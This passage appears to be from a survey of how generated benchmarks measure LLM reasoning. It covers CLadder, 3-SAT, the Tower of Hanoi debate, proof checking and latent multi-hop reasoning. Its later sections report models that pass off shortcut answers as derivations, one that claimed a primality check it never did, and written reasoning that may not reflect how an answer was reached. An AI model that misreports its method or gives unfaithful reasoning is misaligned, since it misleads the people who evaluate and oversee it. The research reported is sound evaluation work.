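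A model this sensitive is unreliable, whatever the cause. It may, for example, rely on superficial patterns or do arithmetic without writing down the steps, which a small change could easily disrupt. These questions all concerned overall probabilities, and GPT-5.2 scored 74.9 percent on that type without reasoning and 99.1 percent with it. The token test appears to have used the version without reasoning, so it provides little evidence about the higher score.

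### The CounterBench result

The audit also tested whether success on CLadder carries over to CounterBench (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a separate set of counterfactual questions about things with nonsense names. OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent, about the same as guessing.

Dai and colleagues got much higher scores on the same 1,200 questions. They report 68.3 percent for OLMo-3.1-32B, which scored 50.4 percent in the audit, and 67.6 percent for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The audit asked for one-word answers, which would have kept many models from working through the problem. That doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 scored only 50.3 percent, since it had reasoning turned on and could work through the problem before answering.

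The wording of the questions may be part of the explanation. In one that Dai and colleagues consider ambiguous, Blaf causes Ziklo, "Ziklo or Blaf" causes Trune, and Trune leads to Lumbo through Vork. Given that Trune has occurred, would Lumbo occur without Ziklo? If "causes" means "always produces, and nothing else does", Blaf must have occurred, because Trune requires Ziklo or Blaf, and Ziklo requires Blaf. Blaf is enough to produce Trune without Ziklo, so Lumbo would still occur and the answer is yes, which matches the answer key. But in ordinary English, people say that smoking causes cancer even though it doesn't always do so. If "causes" is read that way, the answer is uncertain.

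Before concluding that the models can't do this kind of reasoning, a tester should tell them exactly what "causes" means in these questions. Counting how often each model says yes would also help, because a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50 percent on a balanced test.

The random forest's score of 79.1 percent on CounterBench is puzzling too. Clarke and colleagues describe it as transfer from CLadder, but the forest scored at chance on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, the type most similar to CounterBench's questions. If they retrained it on CounterBench, the score would mean that CounterBench has surface patterns of its own. After training on 4,000 CLadder questions, the four open models improved on CounterBench from about 50 percent to between 59.2 and 71.5 percent. So they had learned something useful beyond CLadder, perhaps a pattern common to both tests,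 a convention about what "causes" means, or some real skill with counterfactuals.

### Better generators and trained baselines

Clarke and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is a generator realistic enough that any patterns in its questions also hold in the real world. They doubt anyone can build one without data from real systems.

UniCo's program rejects many questions that a simpler method would solve. This reduced the share of such questions among those about treatment effects from 73.5 to 39.2 percent. It also made the test harder, because Qwen3-8B answered 48.6 percent of the simpler questions correctly but only 17.8 percent of the rest. However, a simpler method still works for about nine in ten questions in two categories about indirect and direct effects.

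A better generator also needs a correct answer key. Dai and colleagues checked 50 CLadder questions and found problems in 8: 2 lacked necessary information, 5 were ambiguous and 1 had the wrong answer in the key. In the question with the wrong answer, an event has a 58 percent chance in 52 percent of cases and a 23 percent chance in the rest. Its overall chance is therefore 41.2 percent, but the answer in the key is that the event is more likely than not. Questions with wrong answers in the key could be useful for an audit, because a model that reasons correctly should give different answers. A model that regularly gave the same wrong answers would probably have learned the generator's patterns.

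The second remedy is to keep the generator and its questions private, as some organizers of causal inference competitions have done. Models then couldn't learn the generator's quirks during training, but they could still compare the first two probabilities, which takes no special knowledge of it.

If neither remedy is practical, the researchers recommend reporting every model's score next to that of a simpler model trained on the public data. This takes little effort, and it would have shown years ago that 85 percent on CLadder is unremarkable. The comparison is most useful when made separately for each type of question. The forest scored 100 percent on collider bias, so a high score there is weak evidence of causal reasoning. It scored 48.6 percent on deterministic counterfactuals, which makes GPT-5.5's 94.0 percent much more impressive. However, a baseline can only rule out shortcuts that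 its features allow it to find, and one that counted words would have made nearly all of CLadder look free of shortcuts.

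## Tests that raise the difficulty setting

A solver that relies on a shortcut should fail once the problems are too hard for the shortcut to work. Researchers therefore often raise a generator's difficulty setting until a model's accuracy falls, and treat that point as the limit of the model's reasoning. But a higher setting usually changes several things at once. It may make the answer longer, a lucky guess less likely or the problem less familiar, and any of these can lower accuracy.

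### Logic formulas near the threshold

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo and five other models on random 3-SAT formulas with up to 10 variables and up to 11 clauses per variable. They wrote some formulas as lists of numbers and others as a group's restaurant order, in which each clause became a person with likes and dislikes among three dishes. The model had to choose dishes that met at least one of each person's preferences, or report that no choice would work.

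GPT-4 did well on 3-SAT formulas with few or many clauses per variable. It succeeded only about 10 percent of the time near the threshold of about 4.267 clauses per variable, where random formulas stop having solutions. Solver programs also take longest near this threshold. The researchers concluded that language models could not do the reasoning that 3-SAT requires.

A year later, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 all showed a similar dip. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, did better near the threshold than the others did on easy formulas. The other models were more accurate on formulas with more solutions, but the number of solutions hardly affected R1's accuracy. In its written reasoning, R1 tried values, found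 contradictions and revised earlier choices, although it sometimes stopped too soon or missed a clause. This time the researchers concluded that R1 showed signs of having learned the underlying reasoning.

The dip rules out formula length as the only cause of the errors. Formulas get longer as clauses are added, so if length alone were responsible, accuracy would keep falling beyond the threshold. But the dip doesn't show that models were searching among assignments and ran into the same difficulty as solver programs, because ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, too few for the exponential growth that makes large formulas hard.

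A solver could show a dip much like GPT-4's without any search, by using the majority vote described earlier on short formulas and answering "no solution" on long ones. The vote sets each variable to its more common form. By a rough calculation, it would solve more than 80 percent of ten-clause formulas. A random assignment, which satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, solves about 26 percent. With 43 clauses, close to the threshold, the vote would solve only about a tenth. With 80 clauses, no more than about 2 percent of formulas have any solution, so "no solution" is almost always right.

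R1's performance does not change with the number of solutions. This is stronger evidence that R1 reasons than the other models' dip in performance is that they don't, because extra solutions help a guesser much more than they help a thorough searcher. A tester could also use only solvable formulas at every density, so that a model could never earn credit by answering that a formula has no solution.

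### Long answers and long searches

The best-known study of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides.
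- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. Each model did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

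*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that much of this collapse came from the design of the test. The reply began as a joke, and Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, but some of its objections are serious. One is that the Tower of Hanoi requires very long answers. To move n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the others back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

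| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at 10 per move | Chance of no errors, at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

Finding these moves takes no search. A solver can move the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, and repeat. The rule is as simple for 15 disks as for 3. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they almost always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The program appears in many textbooks, so this success is not much evidence of planning either.

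The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, which is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the larger sizes, but noted that accuracy had already begun to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. The token limit can't directly explain these failures at smaller sizes. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit to keep their answers short, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

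A small, constant risk of error per move doesn't explain it either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which suggests at least 99.9 percent accuracy per move. At that rate it would have solved about three-quarters of the 8-disk puzzles. The error rate per move must have risen as disks were added, perhaps because the model had more positions to track or stopped working through each move. In either case, the Tower of Hanoi results show a real failure to carry out a long procedure in text. That failure would also explain why supplying the method didn't help. The results reveal little about whether the model can discover such a procedure.

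The River Crossing results had a worse flaw, because the original study counted every response to an unsolvable puzzle as a failure. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticized this mistake, which planting a solution or running a solver first would have prevented. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles from the revised version of their study.

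Their reply on the smaller River Crossing puzzles is stronger. Models mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, so the length of the answer can't be the reason. The number of possible positions can't be the reason either, because six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, have at most 128 arrangements, compared with 6,561 for 8 disks on three pegs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing during training. If so, the size at which a model fails depends on its training data as well as the puzzle, and the researchers caution against comparing sizes across puzzles.

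The Blocks World instructions required the fewest possible moves, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. Lawsen notes that a program can easily find a nearly shortest solution, whereas finding the shortest is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always works. A model that followed the instructions would have attempted a harder problem than the one the researchers graded.

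### What newer models do

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) soon contradicted the broader claim about planning. It tested models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on newly generated planning problems, using a separate program to check every plan. The strongest models outperformed specialized planning software, including winners of the field's main competition.

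Models still fail suddenly on other puzzles when the difficulty setting goes up. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for GPT-5 on 21 kinds of puzzle at four levels, with five problems at each level. The table gives the number solved, followed by the average number of tokens the model wrote.

| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo (a form of Sudoku) | 5 (1,271) | 0 (798) | 5 (7,250) | 4 (17,960) |
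| Keen | 5 (2,319) | 5 (5,098) | 5 (13,840) | 0 (40,030) |
| Mosaic | 5 (1,206) | 5 (3,708) | 4 (21,926) | 0 (8,904) |
| Galaxies | 5 (8,991) | 2 (21,186) | 0 (17,833) | 0 (5,402) |

GPT-5 failed every easy Solo problem but solved every normal one. Its low token count on the easy problems suggests that it barely worked on them, and something about their format may have misled it. Testing only the first two levels would have put the limit of its ability far too low. On Mosaic and Galaxies, it wrote much less at the hard level than at the normal one, similar to how the older models cut back on Apple's larger puzzles. On Keen, it wrote more than ever but still solved none of the problems.

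Srivastava and colleagues designed *BeyondBench* to avoid some of the flaws in Apple's test. They use solver software to check that each problem has an answer, estimate how many tokens the answer needs, and leave out problems that would exceed a model's limit. For a model that can write 32,000 tokens, they stop the Tower of Hanoi at 8 disks. They tested 101 models on 44 tasks, with at least 100 problems per task.

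Accuracy still dropped suddenly as the puzzles got larger. Models that solved 80 to 90 percent of 4-by-4 Sudoku grids solved fewer than 10 percent of 9-by-9 grids, and most openly available models failed the Tower of Hanoi completely with 6 or more disks. With 7 disks, which take 127 moves, models without extended reasoning typically went wrong at move 23 and reasoning models at move 89. The problems fit comfortably within the models' output limits, so those limits can't explain the failures.

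A higher setting did not always make problems harder. In cryptarithmetic, the solver replaces letters with digits so that a sum such as SEND + MORE = MONEY is correct. As the words got longer, the accuracy of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 78.0 to 90.4 percent. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that larger puzzles give a solver more constraints to work with.

GPT-5 ranked first with an overall score of 83.6 percent, but it could run code and use other tools. Without tools, its accuracy fell by about 17 percent, which would put it below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.3 percent. The top score therefore partly measures how well a model can write a program to solve the puzzle, the ability that Lawsen's 15-disk test rewarded.

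### More tedious and less difficult problems

Some researchers have tried to make problems longer without making them harder. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) generated problems that a patient person could do, such as counting how often certain words appear in a paragraph. They varied the number of words to count and the length of the paragraph.

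With one word and a paragraph of at least 50 words, every model tested solved at least 95 percent of the problems at least once in five tries. With six words and at least 150 words of text, GPT-4o's score fell to 30 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's to zero. OpenAI's o1 stayed at 95 percent but dropped below 40 percent when the paragraphs had at least 2,000 words.

Malek and colleagues attribute such failures partly to errors that accumulate over many steps and partly to models overlooking details in long texts. On logic and travel-planning problems, the models also guessed. Some tried a few routes at random, found that none worked and declared the trip impossible. These failures matter to anyone who wants a model to do long, repetitive work reliably. But the same model applies the rule for a single step correctly in shorter problems, so the failures don't show that it lacks the rule.

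The same researchers also edited 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. The question is whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, because the numbers of each color leave different remainders when divided by 3, and the remainders stay different after every meeting. If all the chameleons were one color, the other two numbers would both be zero and have equal remainders.

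The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, so each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and all of them become maroon. Models that did well on the originals often failed the edited versions because they reused steps from the solution to the harder puzzle. They did better when the researchers kept the easy logic but changed the setting, for instance to football fans who switch teams. This means at least some of the failures happened because the models recalled the famous puzzle, not because they couldn't solve the easy one.

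This problem persisted in models from 2026. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared riddles that depend on a trick with versions that removed this difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8 percent of the riddles with a trick correctly but only 30.1 percent of those without one. GPT-5.4 scored 91.1 and 43.5 percent, no better than the older GPT-4.1, which scored 93.5 and 46.6 percent.

### Why difficulty floors don't carry over

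A problem can take less work than its difficulty setting suggests, as most of the randomly drawn graphs did, so the setting doesn't necessarily give a difficulty floor that holds for every solver. The number of conditions in a question can also overstate its difficulty. If a question lists four facts about a song and two are enough to identify it, a solver can ignore the others.

Complexity theory doesn't guarantee a minimum difficulty for small problems either. Srivastava and colleagues label their whole hard suite NP-complete, which suggests that no fast general method is known for any of it. But the suite includes the Tower of Hanoi, which has a simple solution rule. It also includes the problem of multiplying a chain of matrices in the order that takes the fewest operations, which has a fast textbook method that they use to check the answers. The label is correct for logic formulas in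 general, but theirs have only three to eight variables, so a solver never has to try more than 256 assignments.

Many test-makers avoid these theoretical questions by keeping only problems that current models fail, which makes the difficulty relative to the models used as filters. For example, *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests Korean web search with 300 questions written by people and 100 generated by Claude Opus 4.7, which started from a web page and worked backward to a question. The 100 generated questions were those out of 268 candidates that met three conditions: the answer did not appear directly in search results, a solver with the page could find it, and both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash failed to find it by searching.

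| Solver | Written by people | Generated and filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 26.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30.7% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| K-EXAONE | 10.3% | 13.0% |
| People, on 30 questions from each set | 3% | 27% |

The stronger models did much worse on the filtered questions, while the two weakest in the table did slightly better. People, who had 30 minutes per question, solved one of 30 human-written questions and eight of 30 filtered ones. On the same questions, GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the human-written ones and 11 of the filtered ones. The samples are small, and the two sets also differ in subject and length, so the filter may not explain the whole reversal. But we would expect such a reversal if the filter selected for weaknesses that models share. Lee and colleagues sensibly call the generated set a stress test and report its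 results separately.

Difficulty created by a filter can also disappear when new models arrive. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants with the same logic and filtered them in a similar way. The final test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four.

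This filter admits many questions that models usually get right. If each of the five models had a 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, there would still be an 88 percent chance of at least one error in the 20 attempts. Most of the 18 models in the final evaluation came out after the filtering, and by November 2026 the best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try.

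Kelly and colleagues then required a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent. If errors were random, single-try scores of about 97 percent would produce only about 60 percent on this measure. The actual scores are higher because the errors are concentrated in certain questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. All four had passed a check that their logic was the same, so they would have had equal ratings under a difficulty setting based on logic.

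The researchers did not give people the same consistency test. People answered 90.8 percent of the initial questions correctly, without tools and on a single attempt. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21 percent of the time. The test is useful for measuring how reliable a model is, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent than models.

It also shows that different questions are hard for people and for models. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions, where models averaged 98 percent, and most accurate on questions about images, where models averaged 83 percent. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Longer reasoning did not remove this difference. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned longer, its consistency score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical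 and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on images.

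## Checking whether the model followed the planted path

Most of the evidence so far comes from final answers. A tester can also examine how a model reached an answer by reading the steps it wrote or by measuring activity inside the network.

### Proofs that a program can check

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) describes PrOntoQA, a generator whose proofs a program can check line by line. The generator creates a chain of three to ten categories, such as cat, carnivore and mammal, and gives some of them properties. It then puts an individual in one category and climbs the chain one, three or five steps, which become the planted path. In one problem, Fae is a cat, every cat is a carnivore and no carnivore is herbivorous. The model has to say whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. The main version uses invented words such as "wumpus".

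A simple grammar turns the logic into English, and the checker runs the same grammar in reverse on the model's output. It converts "Fae is a carnivore" back into a logical statement and tests whether that statement follows from earlier ones. It also records whether the model skipped a step and whether the step stays on the planted path. For example, a model can validly conclude that Fae is a mammal from the fact that Fae is a carnivore, but this doesn't help prove that Fae is not herbivorous. Each problem has only one proof, so a model that leaves the path has to come back to it.

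Saparov and He tested several versions of GPT-3 in 2022, and only text-davinci-002 did better than guessing. On five-step problems with invented words, 93.2 percent of that model's steps followed from earlier statements by the intended rule, and 5.9 percent did not follow at all. But its accuracy fell to chance when the problem listed the rules in the opposite order to the proof. Failed proofs usually first went wrong at a valid step that left the planted path, and the longer the model stayed off the path, the less likely it was to return. Saparov and He concluded that the model could make individual deductions but had difficulty planning a proof.

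The same model did much better with real categories and true rules. Going from three steps to five did not lower its performance there, because it could use facts learned in training to skip steps.

Saparov and He also found that, across 48 test conditions, accuracy on the true-or-false answers rose and fell with the share of correct proofs, as long as the checker accepted skipped steps and other valid inferences. They took this as a sign that final answers are a good measure of reasoning. But the two averages can rise and fall together even if many right answers come with bad proofs, and guessing gets half of these questions right.

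Newer models can try several steps before choosing one. Rameshkumar and colleagues gave DeepSeek's R1 similar problems with invented words and asked only for the next step of the proof. In one transcript, R1 started from the known fact and followed one rule after another before answering. This takes a lot of text, and some runs ended because the model reached its token limit.

Planning errors have not disappeared, though. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes a problem that GPT-5 got wrong. Slightly simplified, its premises are:

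1. If B and C are both true or both false, then C is true.
2. If B is true, so is A.
3. If A is true, so are B and C.
4. If A is true, so is B, and if C is true, so is A.

The task is to prove that A and C are both true. The key step is to suppose that A is false. Premise 2 then makes B false, and premise 4 makes C false. Because B and C match, premise 1 makes C true, which is a contradiction. A must therefore be true, and premise 3 then makes C true.

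GPT-5 planned to combine "if A, then B" with "if B, then A" to get "if B, then C", which does not follow. It then derived C from A but never proved A, and proving A was the hard part. This is a worse mistake than a valid step in the wrong direction. A single example can't show how often such mistakes happen.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

A program can check PrOntoQA's proofs because their sentences are simple. For harder problems, people or other models have to judge the solutions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) did this for textbook, competition and expert-written questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Most of these questions don't come from generators, but their authors usually had a method in mind.

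Ren and colleagues define "solution hacking" as getting the right answer by replacing an essential step with a shortcut that avoids the ability the question is meant to test and doesn't independently establish the answer. A model might search numerically, try some of the candidates, extend a pattern from a few cases, or guess an answer and check that it fits. For example, one question asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length, which the solver was meant to derive from the law of elasticity. A model got stuck, recalled that the shape is a parabola, and added a two-line justification.

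To identify such cases, experts with doctorates labeled 300 solutions from three models. The researchers then built a panel of three models to judge a much larger set by majority vote. They withheld the reference answer and whether the solution was correct, and no model judged its own work. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent if every solution were called clean. It missed 39 percent of the hacks the experts found and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the clean solutions.

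Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because the panel's misses outnumbered its false alarms. At those error rates, however, the panel would overcount hacks if they made up fewer than about 30 percent of the solutions. A separate correction for how the researchers chose the 300 solutions raised an earlier judge's estimates in all three subjects. The rates are therefore probably too low overall, but not necessarily for every model.

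The panel flagged as hacks 2.2 percent of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3 percent of those to competition problems and 37.4 percent of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, even though the definition of a hack requires a right one. The share of correct answers that the panel judged to be hacks is more useful for interpreting a score. The table gives this share for seven of the eleven models on the two harder sets.

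| Model | Correct answers | Hacks among correct answers | Correct and clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 had the most correct answers, but Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had more that were both correct and clean. Newer versions in a family usually hacked less. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, since the panel flagged 38.2 percent of all its solutions, compared with 20.9 percent for Opus 4.7.

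The researchers also tested whether models depended on these shortcuts by telling three models to avoid them and letting the models decline any problem they could not solve rigorously. Under the strictest instruction, the share of hacks fell from 22.3 to 6.9 percent, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent, and the models declined 22.5 percent of the problems. The share of correct and clean solutions fell slightly, from 34.7 to 31.3 percent, when it should have risen if the models could have solved the hacked problems properly.

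The instruction's effect varied by type of problem. On competition mathematics, one version raised the share of solutions that were both correct and clean from 51.9 to 56.2 percent, so the models had sometimes taken shortcuts they did not need. In physics, the strictest version lowered that share from 26.7 to 20.9 percent, which suggests that it also discouraged some sound work.

### When a different method is valid

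A solution can leave the planted path and still be good. Ren and colleagues allow for this, and compare two chemistry solutions in which the model tried out candidates. In one, the model used the data to derive an equation relating the masses in an unknown metal salt. It then tried iron, checked every condition, and used the equation to rule out other metals. In the other, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81 percent metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that the percentage matched. It never calculated that thallium carbonate would be 87 percent metal and thallium nitrate 77 percent, so it had no grounds for excluding them.

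A useful criterion is to count a method as valid if the written argument would establish the answer for someone who did not already know it, even if the method strays far from the planted path. The thallium solution fails because it does not rule out other candidates. Answering "yes" to a SimpleLogic problem because it has many rules also fails, since the number of rules only makes that answer likely. Trying all sixteen assignments of a four-variable formula passes because it covers every possible case.

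A valid method may still bypass the ability the test is supposed to measure, which is a fault in the test rather than the solution.

Ren and colleagues combine these two problems in their definition, which leads to a questionable verdict on one of their main examples. The task was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model calculated the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one matched. The researchers call this a hack partly because the model only verified that its candidate had the right product. That check is enough to prove the answer, because a whole number has only one factorization into primes. The method is therefore valid, although it may avoid the number theory that the question's author had in mind. An author who wants to test that theory should choose numbers that a short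 search can't find.

Checking each step for errors cannot replace this criterion. When Ren and colleagues tried an ordinary step checker on correct answers, it passed 14.7 percent of the hacks and flagged 53.0 percent of the clean solutions for small slips. A hack can pass because a model can test one candidate without error and still have no reason to reject the others.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

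A model may also reach an answer by one method and write down another. In one solution that Ren and colleagues examined, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number equals 23 × 23 × 1,867. The automatic judge accepted the claim, and an expert found the error by doing the arithmetic. The model that recalled the shape of the elastic rope wrote that it had, but without that remark its solution would have looked more like a derivation.

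*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a search for such cases in models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers kept only correct answers and counted a case only if the stated argument depended on an illogical step that the model never acknowledged. They argue by contradiction, assuming that the written steps produced the answer and then finding something that conflicts with this assumption.

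A tester could test the connection more directly by changing one written step and having the model continue from there. If the final answer usually stayed the same, the model probably did not depend on that step.

Whether the model guessed its answer before writing the steps matters more in some tests than in others. If a test requires a proof, a valid proof is good evidence that the model can produce one, even if it guessed the conclusion first, as mathematicians often do. If a test requires only a yes or no, the steps matter as evidence of how the model reached its answer, and they are poor evidence if the model added them afterward.

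### Two hops without written steps

Conversely, a model can carry out steps that it never writes down. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) looked for such steps in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is named". Stevie Wonder links the two facts behind this prompt, which are who sings the song and who that singer's mother is.

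For the first hop, they read the network's internal state just after the song title and measured how strongly it pointed to the name "Stevie". They then repeated the measurement with "Superstition" replaced by another song, such as "Thriller". The original title gave the stronger signal in 71 percent of cases for the smallest model and 78 percent for the largest, where chance would be 50 percent.

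For the second hop, the researchers altered the model's internal state to slightly strengthen the signal for "Stevie". If the model used the singer's identity, its predictions should have moved closer to those it made when the prompt named Stevie Wonder directly. This happened in 64 percent of cases for the smallest model and 61 percent for the largest. Larger models were therefore better at identifying the singer but not at using that information. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes later research with a similar result, in which a model retrieves the linking name but its later layers often fail to use it.

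The results also varied greatly with the kind of fact. When the prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for the president, the first-hop effect appeared in at least 92 percent of cases in every model and the second-hop effect in at least 82 percent. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 kinds of prompt showed both effects together more than 64 percent of the time. The paper's summary gives 80 percent instead of 64, but 80 percent was the threshold for each hop separately. Across all prompts, both effects appeared together in at most 46 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance.

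Yang and colleagues measured changes inside the network instead of scoring answers, so a lucky guess could not count as success. But their method does not show that the two hops determined the final answer, because the model may have reached it another way. For example, a model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have been trained on many documents that mention both "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono", so it could answer without first identifying John Lennon.

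Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, excluded this possibility by training models on invented facts. The models learned that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included 450 such pairs with answers to their two-hop questions. The researchers then asked two-hop questions about 243 other pairs. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o had learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance.

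One possible cause is that a network processes its layers in order, so it can't use the first fact to look up the second if it stores the second in an earlier layer. Balesni and colleagues tried training Llama to store the facts in the right order and training it to represent the linking name internally, but neither helped.

The models did better in less artificial conditions. They could sometimes combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one, such as a fictional person's favorite programming language and the creator of that language. Llama almost always answered correctly when asked for the invented fact alone, compared with about 65 percent of the time for the real fact alone and about 20 percent for the two-hop question. This suggests it succeeded in roughly three of every ten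 cases where it could recall both facts.

Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can do two-hop reasoning internally, and that a test can easily exaggerate or hide this ability. They also cite work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that found real two-hop circuits alongside shortcut circuits. A single right answer may therefore depend partly on both kinds of circuit.

More recent models do much better on real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5 percent of the time. Greenblatt also tried to combine facts that rarely appear together.

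Answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent. Gemini also got 34 percent of the three-hop questions right, but no model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46 to 60 percent, apparently by giving it more room to compute. There is a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because its reasoning can't be turned off. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but the service may sometimes have hidden the reasoning.

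Much smaller training runs barely produce this ability. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years and links other people to them with statements such as "born in the same year as". The model must directly give the birth year of one of the others. Among models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, only the largest transformers reached about 50 percent accuracy, compared with a third for guessing. Most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text to the prompt.

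### A model trained on generated arithmetic

The strongest evidence that generated problems can teach real multi-step computation comes from an earlier paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on school-style word problems. Each problem describes, in randomly ordered sentences, how quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom depend on other quantities. All results are remainders after division by 23, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

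The generator can produce at least 90 trillion solution patterns for the harder training problems, without counting differences in numbers or names. The researchers kept the patterns in the training and test sets separate, so the model could not succeed by memorizing them. They also checked every calculation in the model's written solutions, not just the final answer. The model solved about 99 percent of new problems of the kind it had trained on. Its accuracy fell only to about 80 percent on problems that took up to 32 operations, although its training problems took at most 21.

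The model's solutions also rarely included unnecessary steps. Suppose that X is 3 + 2, E is 3 + X and Y is X + 2, and the question asks for Y. The model almost always skipped quantities like E, which aren't needed for the answer. To do that, it had to determine before it started writing which quantities it would need.

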